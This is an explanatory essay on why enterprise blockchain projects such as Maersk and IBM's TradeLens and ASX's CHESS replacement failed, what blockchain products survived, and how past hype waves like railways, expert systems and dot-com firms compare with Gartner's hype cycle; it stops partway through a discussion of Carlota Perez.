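Many people who found work in the blockchain boom built systems for large companies. Two of the most ambitious were a shipping platform from Maersk and IBM and a new settlement system for the Australian stock exchange. After years of work, both projects stopped in November 2022, twelve days apart.

### TradeLens, a platform for competitors

One container shipment can involve more than 40 organisations, including the exporter, truckers, ports, a shipping line and customs offices. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) is based on 24 interviews, mostly with industry managers. Companies exchanged documents by fax, email and ageing electronic formats, and staff spent a lot of time reconciling them. A project leader at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev described customs offices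 that accept stamps only in black ink. If the company forgets to use black ink, the container waits in port at $150 a day while a new document travels by post.

Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line, started a blockchain trial with IBM in the summer of 2016. In January 2018 the two announced a joint company, with Maersk to hold 51% and IBM 49% (Hackett, 2018, in Fortune). Their platform, TradeLens, launched that year and was meant to cut the cost of shipping, replace paper, and show everyone involved where a container was.

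Maersk and IBM chose a blockchain because the platform's users would be competitors. On an ordinary database run by Maersk, other shipping lines would have to trust Maersk not to alter their records. An IBM manager told Jovanovic and colleagues that no organisation could change the history of a shared ledger on its own. This also helped customs authorities, which wanted a reliable record of who had entered what.

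TradeLens used a permissioned blockchain. Each shipping line had its own channel, which other lines could read only if they were part of the transaction. Lines could also run a computer that checked new entries and kept a copy of the ledger. Sensitive documents stayed on a single computer, and the ledger held only their hashes. The slow part was connecting each participant's software and translating its data into a common format, which would have been much the same with an ordinary database. The head of one terminal company said the benefit for him was having one connection to the platform instead of 15 to shippers, which does not require a blockchain either.

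Maersk's competitors were reluctant from the start to join its blockchain shipping platform with IBM. CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* reported in October 2018 that the heads of two large lines, CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, had dismissed the platform as unusable. But according to The Register (2018), Hapag-Lloyd's chief executive thought it could be a good platform technically. He objected that it needed rules that would make it belong to the whole industry.

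Maersk and IBM tried to meet this objection. They replaced the joint company with a "joint collaboration", put Maersk's side into a separate subsidiary that was supposed to treat Maersk like any other customer, and set up an advisory board of users. But they kept the intellectual property rights. A shipping analyst told Jovanovic and colleagues that giving every shipping line a veto would bring decisions to a halt, while keeping control would immediately alienate the other lines.

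Maersk's big competitors eventually joined TradeLens. According to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*, CMA CGM and MSC joined in May 2019, and Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express in July. With Maersk, that made five of the six largest lines. Connecting them took much longer. IBM's *Hapag Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021) appeared almost two years after those two lines had joined, so all five were fully connected for only about 17 months before TradeLens ended.

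On 29 November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would shut TradeLens down. According to Maersk (2022), the companies had built a viable platform but had not achieved the "full global industry collaboration" it needed, and it could not support itself financially as an independent business. Lyon, a technology adviser at the logistics research firm Ti Insight, reported that TradeLens had by then processed more than 70 million containers and 36 million documents. Maersk did not say what the project had cost.

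TradeLens had 70 million containers on its platform, but that was not enough for it to succeed. It was selling a view of the whole journey, which fails if one participant is missing. If ten organisations handle a shipment and each has a 90% chance of being on the platform, the chance that all ten are on it is 35% (0.9^10). For the other 65% of shipments, the customer still has to telephone someone. Some customs authorities also insisted on paper originals, so even a complete digital record did not always replace the paper. Companies also benefited by different amounts, which made it hard to decide who should pay. IBM's vice president for blockchain expected outside developers to build paid applications on the platform, but TradeLens itself had made all three that existed at the time of the study.

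Najati, in *Exploring the failure factors of blockchain adopting projects* (2025), blames weak participation, unclear governance and worries about confidentiality. Lyon argues that people's ability to use blockchains failed, not the blockchains themselves. Both explanations are consistent with Maersk's account. But the ledger was meant to make competitors willing to share a platform. With it, Hapag-Lloyd could trust that nobody would secretly rewrite a record, but still could not know who would set the prices or who would profit if the platform became indispensable.

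Neutral ownership may not have been enough to keep a platform running. Twelve European banks jointly owned we.trade, a blockchain platform for financing trade, which also failed in 2022. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, another trade platform, Contour, bought we.trade's rulebook. Contour closed in late 2023.

### A new settlement system for the Australian exchange

When someone sells a share, the exchange has to record the new owner and move the money, a process called settlement. In Australia, a system called CHESS has done this since about 1994. ASX, the company that runs the exchange, wanted to replace CHESS's old code, keep its existing functions and add new ones. It also planned to let brokers and others connect directly to the ledger.

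In January 2016 ASX chose Digital Asset, an American startup, to develop a prototype, and in December 2017 it confirmed that the new CHESS would run on a distributed ledger, a type of shared record that includes blockchains. ASX later told a parliamentary inquiry that the technology had looked "potentially transformational" and that it had spent two years testing whether the technology could meet the required standards. An official from ASIC, the Australian securities regulator, told the same inquiry that ASX's senior leaders had made the decision without much evidence of consultation, and that their confidence later became overconfidence. Both accounts appear in the Parliament of Australia's *The ASX CHESS Replacement Project*. ASX had also acquired 5% of Digital Asset, and its deputy chief executive sat on the startup's board, according to DigFin.

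ASX had planned to switch over in April 2021. In March 2020 it announced a delay, citing the pandemic, requests from users and its own readiness. That October it moved the date to April 2023. Meanwhile, it opened test systems, and brokers, share registries and software companies rebuilt their own systems to fit. In August 2022, after further delays, ASX asked the consulting firm Accenture to review the software.

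Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) found that the main problem arose when many transactions needed to change the same record. Suppose a broker's holding of one company's shares is a single record, and each change requires a round trip to the ledger that takes a tenth of a second. The ledger can make only ten changes a second to that record, however many computers the exchange adds, because each change starts from the result of the previous one. A hundred thousand changes would take almost three hours, or less than two minutes if the software grouped them in batches of 100. But the ledger's software limited the size of a batch, and some tasks still had to run one after another.

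These delays arose partly because ASX kept the option of giving customers their own copy of the ledger. Accenture questioned whether ASX needed a system for reaching agreement among several computers at all, since ASX was the central operator and kept the data correct itself. Wüst and Gervais make the same objection in their flow chart to projects that already have a trusted party that is always online.

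The two companies disagree about who was at fault. Digital Asset said early plans had called for two million trades a day, and that the target rose to about 15 million after trading peaked at 7.2 million in March 2020. ASX replied that two million had applied only to the prototype and that the system had always needed to handle ten million at launch. Digital Asset also argued that ASX wanted a transformed system while keeping its old processes, and that ASX's way of combining trades before settling them would not scale on any modern system. Accenture judged the startup's code to be of high quality and did not blame it for the main problems.

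Accenture found that ASX had received 63% of the planned work for testing, which press reports often describe as the software being 63% complete. Most of that work covered the system's functions, and much of the work on speed and reliability was unfinished. Accenture also expected about 45% of the delivered functions to need changes. Digital Asset told the inquiry it had delivered more than 90% of the scope before ASX added late requirements. Both figures could be right. For example, 90 delivered units would be 90% of an original 100-unit plan but 63% of a plan that had grown to 143 units.

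ASX's management of the project was also at fault. Two law academics, Helen Bird and William Klein, told the inquiry that ASX had never settled whether it wanted a like-for-like replacement or a platform for selling new services, and that the design kept changing while programmers were building it. ASX answered that it had consulted users for two years and that they had rejected a like-for-like replacement. The Parliament of Australia also records that some users formed a lobby because they suspected ASX would use the system to take over work they did themselves.

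On 21 December 2021 the project's steering group gave it a "red" status, which meant serious unresolved problems. ASX's boards learned this on 9 February 2022, but they also heard that management thought the project was still on track because Digital Asset's chief executive had verbally promised to deliver the next stage by early April. The next day ASX told the market that the project was "progressing well". Six weeks later it said a delay was very likely, and on 17 November it paused the project.

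In June 2026 ASX admitted that its statement had been misleading. On 3 July a federal judge ordered it to pay a penalty of A$20.5 million and A$3 million in costs in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (Markovic, 2026). ASX is a listed company as well as an exchange, so the ruling concerned what it had told investors, not whether choosing a blockchain had been reasonable.

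| Who paid | Cost of the abandoned system |
|---|---|
| ASX | A$245–255 million written off, before tax |
| Members of the stockbrokers' association | A$69 million, from the third of members who replied to a survey |
| Computershare, a share registry | A$15–20 million, and more than 60 people over five years |
| All other firms together | more than A$100 million, by the estimate of a competing exchange |

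The entries overlap, so adding them all up would overstate the total, but the write-off and the competitor's estimate together suggest about A$350 million. ASX set up a programme worth up to A$70 million for affected firms, according to iTnews' *ASX concedes it must "lift transparency" on core replacement*.

ASX is now replacing CHESS with a conventional product from Tata Consultancy Services instead of the blockchain version. The first stage, which handles clearing (working out what each broker owes after a day's trades), went live on 20 April 2026, ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) reports. The second stage covers settlement and the register of owners. Business News Australia's *ASX agrees to pay $20.5m penalty over misleading statements* estimates that this stage will cost A$270–320 million and gives a target date of 2029. That is more than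 ASX lost on the blockchain version, so some of the expense evidently comes from replacing CHESS at all, whatever the technology. Most of the bottlenecks that caused the blockchain version to fail were in the functions covered by the second stage, which the conventional system has not yet had to handle.

The delay has left ASX running a system from the 1990s, and the exchange has had trading outages and settlement delays. The Straits Times' *Australia’s ASX says ‘turning point’ reached after trading outages* (October 2026) reported that the regulator had ordered ASX to hold an extra A$150 million in capital and renew its infrastructure.

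### Abandoned code and missing results

In *Evolution of blockchain technology* (2017), the consulting firm Deloitte identified more than 86,000 blockchain-related projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Only 8% were active, meaning that somebody had updated them in the previous six months. About 15% of organisations' projects were active, roughly twice the share of individuals' projects. The average project lasted a little over a year.

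Deloitte's 8% figure is less damning than it looks. Anyone can start a project on GitHub in a minute, and many are copies of existing code, class exercises or weekend experiments. A small tool that works may need no updates for years. Deloitte gave no matching figure for other kinds of software, such as mobile games, and most open-source projects on any subject end up idle. Its finding does show that the number of new projects, about 26,000 in 2016 alone, is a poor measure of activity.

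In *Blockchain for International Development* (2018), John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud examined whether blockchain projects had achieved anything. They searched the internet for uses of blockchain in aid work, such as land records or payments to refugees, and documented 43. The project descriptions made large claims, including cost reductions of up to 90%, but the researchers found no evidence for the results in any of the 43, and no account of what the organisers had learned. They then contacted several of the companies by email, by telephone and in person, but none would share data.

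This does not prove that all 43 had failed. Some had only just begun, and a company may decline to share data with strangers for ordinary commercial reasons. But evaluators usually find at least a few reports on aid projects, including critical ones, and here they found nothing. In the model of informational cascades, a single published bad result can be enough to stop companies copying each other, but in 2018 companies could find only claims about these projects, not results.

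Lists of failures need the same care. Najati includes Walmart Canada's system for checking freight invoices among blockchain failures, citing poor coordination. Yet in a 2022 Harvard Business Review article, people from Walmart Canada and its supplier wrote that disputes had fallen from about 70% of invoices to under 1%. They were praising their own project, but their numbers are more specific than anything Burg, Murphy and Pétraud could find. Unlike Maersk, Walmart Canada was the customer of every trucking company on the system and could decide on its own how to check invoices.

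### The products people still use

Bitcoin is the oldest survivor, though few people use it to pay each other, as its inventor intended. Most owners hold it as an investment. In January 2024 the SEC approved funds that own bitcoin and trade on American stock exchanges, so investors can buy it through a normal brokerage account. By the end of 2025 these funds held about 1.3 million coins, more than 6% of all that existed. The price remained volatile, falling from about $126,000 in October 2025 to close to $60,000 the following February.

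Stablecoins have come closer to being a means of payment. These are tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, almost always one US dollar. The issuer keeps the customer's dollar in short-term government debt or a bank, and when the customer returns the token, the issuer pays the dollar back and destroys the token. The peg depends on these reserves. TerraUSD, which relied on trading incentives instead of dollar reserves, collapsed in May 2022, wiping out tens of billions of dollars. Ordinary stablecoins were worth just over $300 billion at the start of 2026, most of it issued by Tether and Circle.

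Promoters often quote the total value of stablecoin transfers, which was about $35 trillion in 2025. In *Stablecoins in payments* (2026), McKinsey and the data company Artemis tried to remove transfers that were not payments, such as traders moving tokens between exchanges, exchanges shifting them among their own accounts, and automated programs passing the same money back and forth many times a day. About $390 billion remained, or roughly 1% of the total, including $226 billion in payments between businesses.

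Sorting transfers this way involves guesswork, because the ledger shows addresses but not purposes. Even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five, though, trading would still dominate. Still, $390 billion a year is a real business. A company paying a supplier in a country with slow or expensive banks can send dollars on a Sunday and have them arrive in minutes.

Tokenised funds are newer. The manager of an ordinary fund, usually one that holds US government debt, records investors' shares as tokens on a blockchain. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched one in March 2024. Traders can use the shares as collateral for loans at any hour while still earning interest, which ordinary stablecoins do not pay. By the end of 2025, tokens backed by US government debt were worth about $9 billion. American money market funds, which hold similar assets, had well over $7 trillion,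 so the tokens equalled about 0.1% of that.

Some ledgers built for businesses also survived. Banks borrow from each other overnight by selling government bonds and agreeing to buy them back the next day, an arrangement known as a repo. Broadridge, a company that processes trades for banks, has run repos on a shared ledger since 2021, and by the end of 2025 it was handling more than $350 billion a day. JPMorgan moves corporate clients' deposits as tokens, and by late 2024 it was moving more than $2 billion a day this way. Both systems are in routine use, though neither gets much public attention.

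Broadridge launched its ledger with technology from Digital Asset and VMware, which were also building the new CHESS at the time. After the Australian project stopped, Digital Asset correctly said that other financial companies were using its products. The outcomes differed because Broadridge put one type of transaction on the ledger, between banks that were already its customers, and could add the banks one at a time, while ASX tried to move every share trade in Australia in a single weekend. Euromoney's *What went wrong with the ASX blockchain landmark?* also points to working blockchain systems at the German and Swiss exchanges, and describes the Australian plan as more complex than either.

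### Why the survivors are in finance

| Product | Size | Whom users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin in US funds | about 1.3 million coins | the fund and the firm that stores its coins |
| Stablecoins | just over $300 billion | the issuer and its reserves |
| Tokenised US government debt | about $9 billion | the fund manager |
| Broadridge's repo ledger | more than $350 billion a day | Broadridge |

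Changing a record is enough to move money or a financial claim, as long as the issuer and the courts accept the ledger. The surviving products therefore avoid the problem Wüst and Gervais found in supply chains, where somebody still has to check the goods.

Financial projects could also earn money before everyone had joined. If a stablecoin issuer earns 4% on $100 billion of reserves and pays its holders nothing, it makes $4 billion a year, whether or not any shop accepts the token. TradeLens, by contrast, had to persuade ports, truckers and governments to take part before it could sell a complete product.

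Stablecoins survived partly because cryptocurrency traders needed dollars they could move at night and at weekends. Much of the demand for the surviving products therefore came from the blockchain industry. Criminals also use stablecoins, for the same reasons as other users. If cryptocurrency trading shrank, a large part of the $300 billion in stablecoins would probably disappear, although businesses might keep using them to pay each other.

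Nearly all the survivors also rely on the kind of trusted party that Bitcoin was designed to remove. Tether and Circle can freeze tokens at a given address and have often done so at the request of the police. Relying on a trusted party makes the products more acceptable to banks and governments, but it also makes the blockchain's contribution harder to judge. Broadridge could run its repo business on an ordinary database, as other firms do. Stablecoins have a better case for using a blockchain, because tokens on a public ledger work with any exchange, wallet or smart contract without the issuer having to connect each one.

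### From mining sites to AI data centres

The boom left behind some physical assets. Bitcoin miners, the companies that run the computers doing proof-of-work, had spent years finding sites with cheap electricity and getting permission to connect to the grid. When demand for AI computing surged, they already had large grid connections, which had become one of the hardest things for a data centre to obtain.

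Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, went bankrupt in December 2022 and came out of bankruptcy in January 2024. That June it began leasing sites to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. By early 2025 the agreements covered about 590 megawatts and were worth about $10.2 billion over 12 years. CoreWeave itself began in 2017 as an ether miner, using graphics chips that can also run AI models. Bitcoin mining machines can only mine, so Core Scientific could reuse its land and power supply for AI but not its machines.

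A rough calculation shows why miners were keen to switch. At the end of 2025 the network paid miners about 450 new bitcoins a day, or about $14.8 billion a year at $90,000 each. If the whole network used 20,000 megawatts, which is plausible for fairly modern machines, each megawatt earned about $740,000 a year. Electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $440,000, leaving $300,000 for the machines and everything else. Core Scientific's leases to CoreWeave bring in about $1.4 million per megawatt a year, and CoreWeave also pays for the electricity.

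An AI data centre costs far more to build than a bitcoin mining shed, so the gap in profit between the two businesses is smaller than the gap in revenue. Other miners still turned to AI. IREN signed a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025, and Bitfarms said the same month that it would wind down bitcoin mining by 2027. These contracts are promises of future payments, and their value depends on tenants who are themselves relying on the AI boom. The sites did turn out to be worth something to shareholders who held on, but because of AI rather than any lasting blockchain product.

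### Were the trials too early, or the rules too strict?

Defenders of blockchain say that the trials of 2016 to 2022 came too early. This argument has some force for the Australian exchange, since one of Accenture's representatives described the technology as "nascent" and said that exchanges elsewhere were taking smaller steps. But Broadridge's ledger went live in 2021 with the same suppliers, so the technology was ready for a narrow job. The argument is weaker for TradeLens, because Maersk said that the platform worked, and better software would not have made Hapag-Lloyd more willing to depend on a company that belonged to its competitor.

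A more persuasive reply is that the law held these projects back and has since changed. This is clearly true of bitcoin funds. The SEC had refused them for a decade until a court ruled against it in August 2023, and investors put tens of billions of dollars into them within the first year. It is partly true of trade documents. Britain did not give electronic bills of lading (the documents that prove who owns a cargo) the same legal standing as paper until September 2023, months after TradeLens went offline, and much of world trade uses English law. The change would have helped TradeLens, but it helps any secure electronic system equally, so it does not show that shipping needs a blockchain.

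In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which requires stablecoin issuers to hold full reserves in safe assets. Supporters expected clear rules to bring in banks and large companies. The total value of stablecoins grew by nearly 60% in 2024, before the law, and by about 50% in 2025. The law may have kept growth from slowing, and the expectation that it would pass probably encouraged buyers from late 2024, but growth did not visibly jump after it passed. Its main requirements are due to take effect by January 2027, so their effect on growth cannot be measured yet.

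In April 2026 an ASX executive said that tokenisation was "absolutely not off the agenda" and that the exchange had chosen its new supplier partly because the supplier's system could connect to tokenised markets later (AFR, *ASX reaches innovation inflection point*, 2026). This time the conventional system comes first, and any tokens will have to work alongside it.

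## What earlier waves left behind, and how often the hype cycle holds

When TradeLens shut down and token prices collapsed in 2022, blockchain's supporters could take comfort from Gartner's hype cycle, in which technologies recover after falling into the "trough of disillusionment." That comfort is justified only if most technologies do recover. Several people have checked, mainly by going through Gartner's old charts.

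### How many technologies complete the curve

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed all 17 of Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, after finding no useful retrospective. More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, about 50 of them for only one year. He concluded that the median technology does not follow the curve, as quoted in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*.

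The same year, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own databases for technologies that had passed through the phases, and found that the records did not fit the model consistently. They still thought hype worth studying, and suggested that researchers look for a peak, a disappointment and a recovery within existing models of a technology's life cycle, which do not assume that all three will occur.

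The Economist extended Mullany's work in August 2024, adding its own calculations to Gartner's data. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then to despondency, and finally to wide adoption. It found that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

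Together, the two estimates imply that if 20 of every 100 technologies complete the curve, and they are the four in ten that leave the trough, then 50 entered it and 30 stayed there. The other 50 either spread without a trough or faded without a boom. These numbers are approximate because The Economist may have counted its two figures over different groups. Even so, a recovery chance of about 40% is a better starting estimate for blockchain in 2022 than the one the curve gives.

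*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites an analysis of 151 technologies by Kaivo-Oja (2020), who found, by contrast, that most moved through all five phases. Kaivo-Oja appears to have used Gartner's charts too, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how each researcher sorted the cases. For example, Mullany counted cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that had moved along the curve fairly predictably, while The Economist lists cloud computing as a technology that never had a bust and home 3D printing as one that never came back.

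### Why the charts are poor data

Gartner's analysts use share prices, press mentions and clients' enquiries to agree on a technology's place on the curve, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. These measure interest or confidence, not how many people use the technology.

Gartner's analysts also have to place every technology on the same curve. Even one that grows steadily for 15 years must go at the peak, in the trough or on the slope. In 2014 they put cloud computing in the trough, though revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, grew by about half that year, from $3.1 billion to $4.6 billion. Researchers who find that technologies on these charts pass through the five phases may therefore partly be measuring the analysts' belief that technologies do so. This makes evidence against the curve from Gartner's data more convincing than evidence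 for it.

Counting labels on the yearly charts can also make the curve look worse than it is. A technology that vanishes from the next year's chart may have failed, but it may also have become too ordinary to list or merged with something else. Linden and Fenn give the example of machine learning and statistical regression, which combined in the 1990s under the name "data mining" and would be counted as two disappearances.

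Slow technologies cause a similar problem. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that worked but had too few buyers. Netflix began streaming films four years later. Mark Raskino of Gartner told The Irish Times that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, whereas Mullany's charts covered 17 years. Some of The Economist's six in ten may yet return. But anyone who allows 30 years for a recovery can defend almost any failed technology for decades.

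Despite this mixed record, Mullany thought the curve owed its reputation to memory, because people are surrounded by the technologies that succeeded and rarely think about the others. Of the 50 technologies above that entered the trough, 20 recovered and 30 did not. If people later remembered all 20 successes but only three of the failures, 87% of the technologies they remembered would have recovered, compared with the true share of 40%.

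The curve may also describe people's expectations well but technologies badly. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a computer simulation in which expectations respond to a technology's performance and media attention amplifies them. In preliminary runs, expectations overshot, as in the first half of Gartner's curve. This shows that feedback between press and public could cause such an overshoot, but a simulation cannot show how often one happens. The paper calls the evidence for real hype cycles mixed.

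### What Gartner tells clients to do with it

Gartner presents the chart as a way for clients to learn about a technology in the context of their industry and their appetite for risk. It says a company that accepts losses may move early, a more cautious one should insist on a cost-benefit analysis, and one with too many unanswered questions should wait for others to show results. Linden and Fenn warned against relying on the chart to choose between technologies and recommended methods that rate opportunities against one another.

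This advice is sensible, and most of it would hold even if no technology followed the curve. A company should not buy something because it is fashionable, whatever happens to it later. The advice for the trough depends more on whether technologies follow the curve. Linden and Fenn imagined planners telling their colleagues to start looking then, because solid products were emerging. If six in ten technologies stay in the trough, planners first have to find out which technologies have solid products.

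Linden and Fenn used the word "inevitably" about overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but not about recovery, and they listed several kinds of technology that never reach the plateau. People who cite the curve as a reason to expect recovery are therefore claiming more than its makers did.

The averages do not explain why some waves left something behind. For that, it is more useful to examine what promoters promised, what companies built, who lost money and what stayed in use in individual waves.

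### British railways in the 1840s

Railways already worked before the mania, and the line from Liverpool to Manchester had carried paying passengers since 1830. By the late 1830s trains had cut the journey from London to Glasgow to 24 hours, according to the investment firm Winton (2018), and many people thought the national network was complete. In the early 1840s, railway companies' generous dividends attracted investors, many of whom believed the shares would be safe even in a panic.

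It was easy to buy too many shares because buyers usually paid only a deposit at first, often about a tenth of the price. They owed the rest in instalments, which the company would "call" as it built the line. Someone with £100 could sign up for £1,000 of shares and hope to sell them before the calls came.

In 1844 Britain had 2,240 miles of railway. The average mile had cost about £35,700 to build and earned £3,280 a year. If operating costs took 40% of that revenue, about £1,970 was left, a return of 5.5%, when government bonds paid about 3%. But new lines had to serve smaller towns or compete with existing routes, and by 1850 revenue per mile had fallen by about a third. With the same assumptions about costs, the return was then about 3.7% before interest on debt.

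Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that investors could have known this, because trustworthy figures available at the time showed that there would not be enough demand for the planned lines. Even Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters bought shares. The economist Gareth Campbell is less critical of the investors. He found that they priced railway shares roughly in line with the following year's dividends but misjudged the years after that. Both could be right, since a company's dividends usually stay high until its new lines open.

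Some of the dividends were also fictitious. FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania* describes a time without national accounting standards or regular independent audits. George Hudson, who controlled more than 1,000 miles of track, paid dividends out of his companies' capital, so some shareholders received money that investors had just put in.

Between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, an index of British railway shares fell by 64%. The Brontë sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one of George Hudson's lines and lost heavily. Shareholders still owed instalments on their shares, so companies called in that money after the crash and kept building. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, and most of it stayed in use for a century or more.

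The Economist treats the railways as a classic case of the hype cycle. The description fits railway share prices but not passenger journeys, which roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850. Investors were right that people wanted to travel by train, but they overestimated how much a mile of track would earn.

### Expert systems in the 1980s

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by following if-then rules. Programmers wrote the rules after interviewing the specialist, and the program combined them to reach conclusions about new cases. Promoters said companies would be able to store scarce expertise in software and copy it to every office.

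The best-known example was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used successfully from 1980 to check customers' orders and choose parts that fitted together. By one estimate it was saving the company $40 million a year by 1986. Other large companies built their own systems, and Japan's government began a ten-year programme in 1982 to develop computers for this kind of AI. Annual sales in the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many customers bought specialised computers that ran Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers.

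The makers of Lisp machines lost money first. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics, the leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1993. Customers had the separate problem of keeping the rules correct. A system with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. XCON grew past 10,000 rules, and its staff had to revise them whenever the company changed its products.

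T. Grandon Gill later traced the first wave of commercial expert systems in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995). Companies had stopped using most of them between 1987 and 1992, and only about a third were thriving. The systems usually failed because users had never accepted them, the developers had left, nobody had planned for maintenance, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than for technical or financial reasons. Quality circles declined in those years for similar reasons.

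In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed expert systems among the AI technologies that had shrunk to niche uses, with much less impact than the hype had suggested. The method has survived better than the label, and programs still use hand-written rules to process tax returns and insurance claims and to detect dangerous combinations of medicines, usually under a name like "business rules". These are lasting products by the test used here for blockchain, though they fall far short of what promoters promised.

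### Dot-com companies

In the late 1990s, forecasters predicted that everyone would soon do all their shopping online. Investors adopted a strategy they called "Get Big Fast", on the theory that the first company to grow large in an online market would keep it. The Nasdaq index, which contained most of the internet companies, peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and closed at 1,185 on 23 September 2002, a fall of 77%. The Economist counts 135 big dot-com companies that failed after the crash.

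Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, found that 48% of 788 internet companies still offered their service in 2004, though most people think nearly all dot-com companies disappeared. They drew their sample from 1,142 requests for money that a single venture fund had received. Famous companies would have been a biased sample, because a spectacular failure makes a company famous. The fund's files included 1,003 internet companies, from which the economists dropped 205 that had never opened a website with something to sell and ten with incomplete data. They used archived copies of websites to date the closures.

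The survival rate depends on what counts as a survivor and what counts as a company.

| Way of counting | Survivors | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Goldfarb and colleagues counted | about 378 | 788 | 48% |
| Treating 57 survivors that another company bought as closures | about 321 | 788 | 41% |
| Also including the 205 that never opened | about 321 | 993 | 32% |

Even the lowest figure is far above the 10% or less that most people would guess. A separate study of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, described in an article reproduced by CIO Index, found that 55% were still active two years after the Nasdaq's low.

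The closure rates were also ordinary for a young industry. Between 6% and 15% of the internet companies closed in each year from 2000 to 2003, and 19% closed in 2004. American car makers closed at a rate of 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and 21% a year during the shakeout of 1910 and 1911. Tyre makers closed at a rate of 10% a year until 1921, when 30% closed.

Goldfarb and colleagues found no link between survival and outside funding, although venture-backed companies had raised $23.5 million on average and other funded companies only $2.8 million. Venture funds claim to pick better companies and to help them, so their companies should have lasted longer. The economists attribute the result to an informational cascade, in which each fund saw the others making large bets, took these as evidence that large bets were right, and pushed companies to grow faster than their markets allowed.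 Webvan, an online grocer, tried to be the first in many cities and went bankrupt in 2001. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, contrasts it with FreshDirect, which refined its methods at a single site in Queens, New York, before expanding.

The economists go further and suggest that the boom produced too few companies, because founders who could have run a good small business online believed that only a giant could succeed. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2006), where two of them taught, led its announcement with this idea. The evidence is indirect, since companies may have survived because they had few competitors or because a website is much cheaper to keep running than a car factory.

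A company can survive and still lose its investors a lot of money. Hendershott (2004), cited by Goldfarb and colleagues, estimated that each dollar of venture money put into dot-com companies between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Nearly all of that gain came from a handful of companies funded by 1997, and investors who came in near the peak mostly lost money.

### The surplus cable

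Telephone companies had meanwhile laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre across the United States, according to *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025). They relied on a claim by the telephone company WorldCom that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, yearly doubling multiplies traffic by eight, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000.

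Engineers made the surplus worse by learning to send many colours of light through one fibre, which let each cable carry far more than its owner had planned. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre was still unused. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with more than $12 billion of debt, and new owners took control of it for $250 million.

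The new owners could charge low prices and still make a profit because they did not have to earn back the cost of building the network. The cheap capacity helped companies that started sending video over the internet a few years later. The Economist describes the fibre as the infrastructure of today's internet. The telephone companies' shareholders and lenders had in effect subsidised it.

### Home 3D printing and cloud computing

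A 3D printer builds an object by adding thin layers of material, usually melted plastic. Factories had used these machines for prototypes since the 1980s. Around 2012 promoters began to say that every home would have one and people would print toys and spare parts instead of buying them. In 2013 Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought the home-printer company MakerBot for about $400 million in stock. Shares in its competitor 3D Systems reached almost $100 in January 2014 and were below $10 two years later.

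Home 3D printers stayed in use among hobbyists, in schools and in small workshops. Newer machines are faster and much easier to use, and by early 2025 manufacturers were shipping about a million cheap printers every three months. That is a good business, but at that rate it would take centuries to reach all of the world's two billion or more households. The Economist is right that the promise never came back, even though sales did. The main obstacle was always that few people often need a custom plastic object, and a factory can make a standard one for less.

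Cloud computing means renting computers and storage over the internet instead of buying them. Amazon began selling it in 2006 and charged by the hour, so a customer could try it for a few dollars and stop at any time. Amazon's cloud revenue grew from $3.1 billion in 2013 to more than $100 billion in 2024 without falling in any year. The Economist lists cloud computing, solar power and social media among the technologies that spread with no bust.

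Linden and Fenn called such cases "fast-track" technologies. The signs they listed include high value, ease of use, several strong vendors and the ability to run on existing infrastructure. Cloud computing had all of these by about 2010, partly because the surplus fibre had already made fast connections cheap.

Whether cloud computing avoided a bust also depends on when its history starts. If the application service providers of around 2000, most of which failed, count as cloud computing, then the technology went through its peak and trough before it got its current name. Use of solar power grew steadily, but falling prices ruined many manufacturers, including Suntech, once the largest panel maker, which defaulted on its debts in 2013.

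### Carlota Perez's theory of crashes

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argued that major technologies normally go through a crash before they come into wide use, and that the whole sequence takes roughly half a century.

1. A group of new technologies appears when older industries are offering poor returns, so investors are looking for something else.
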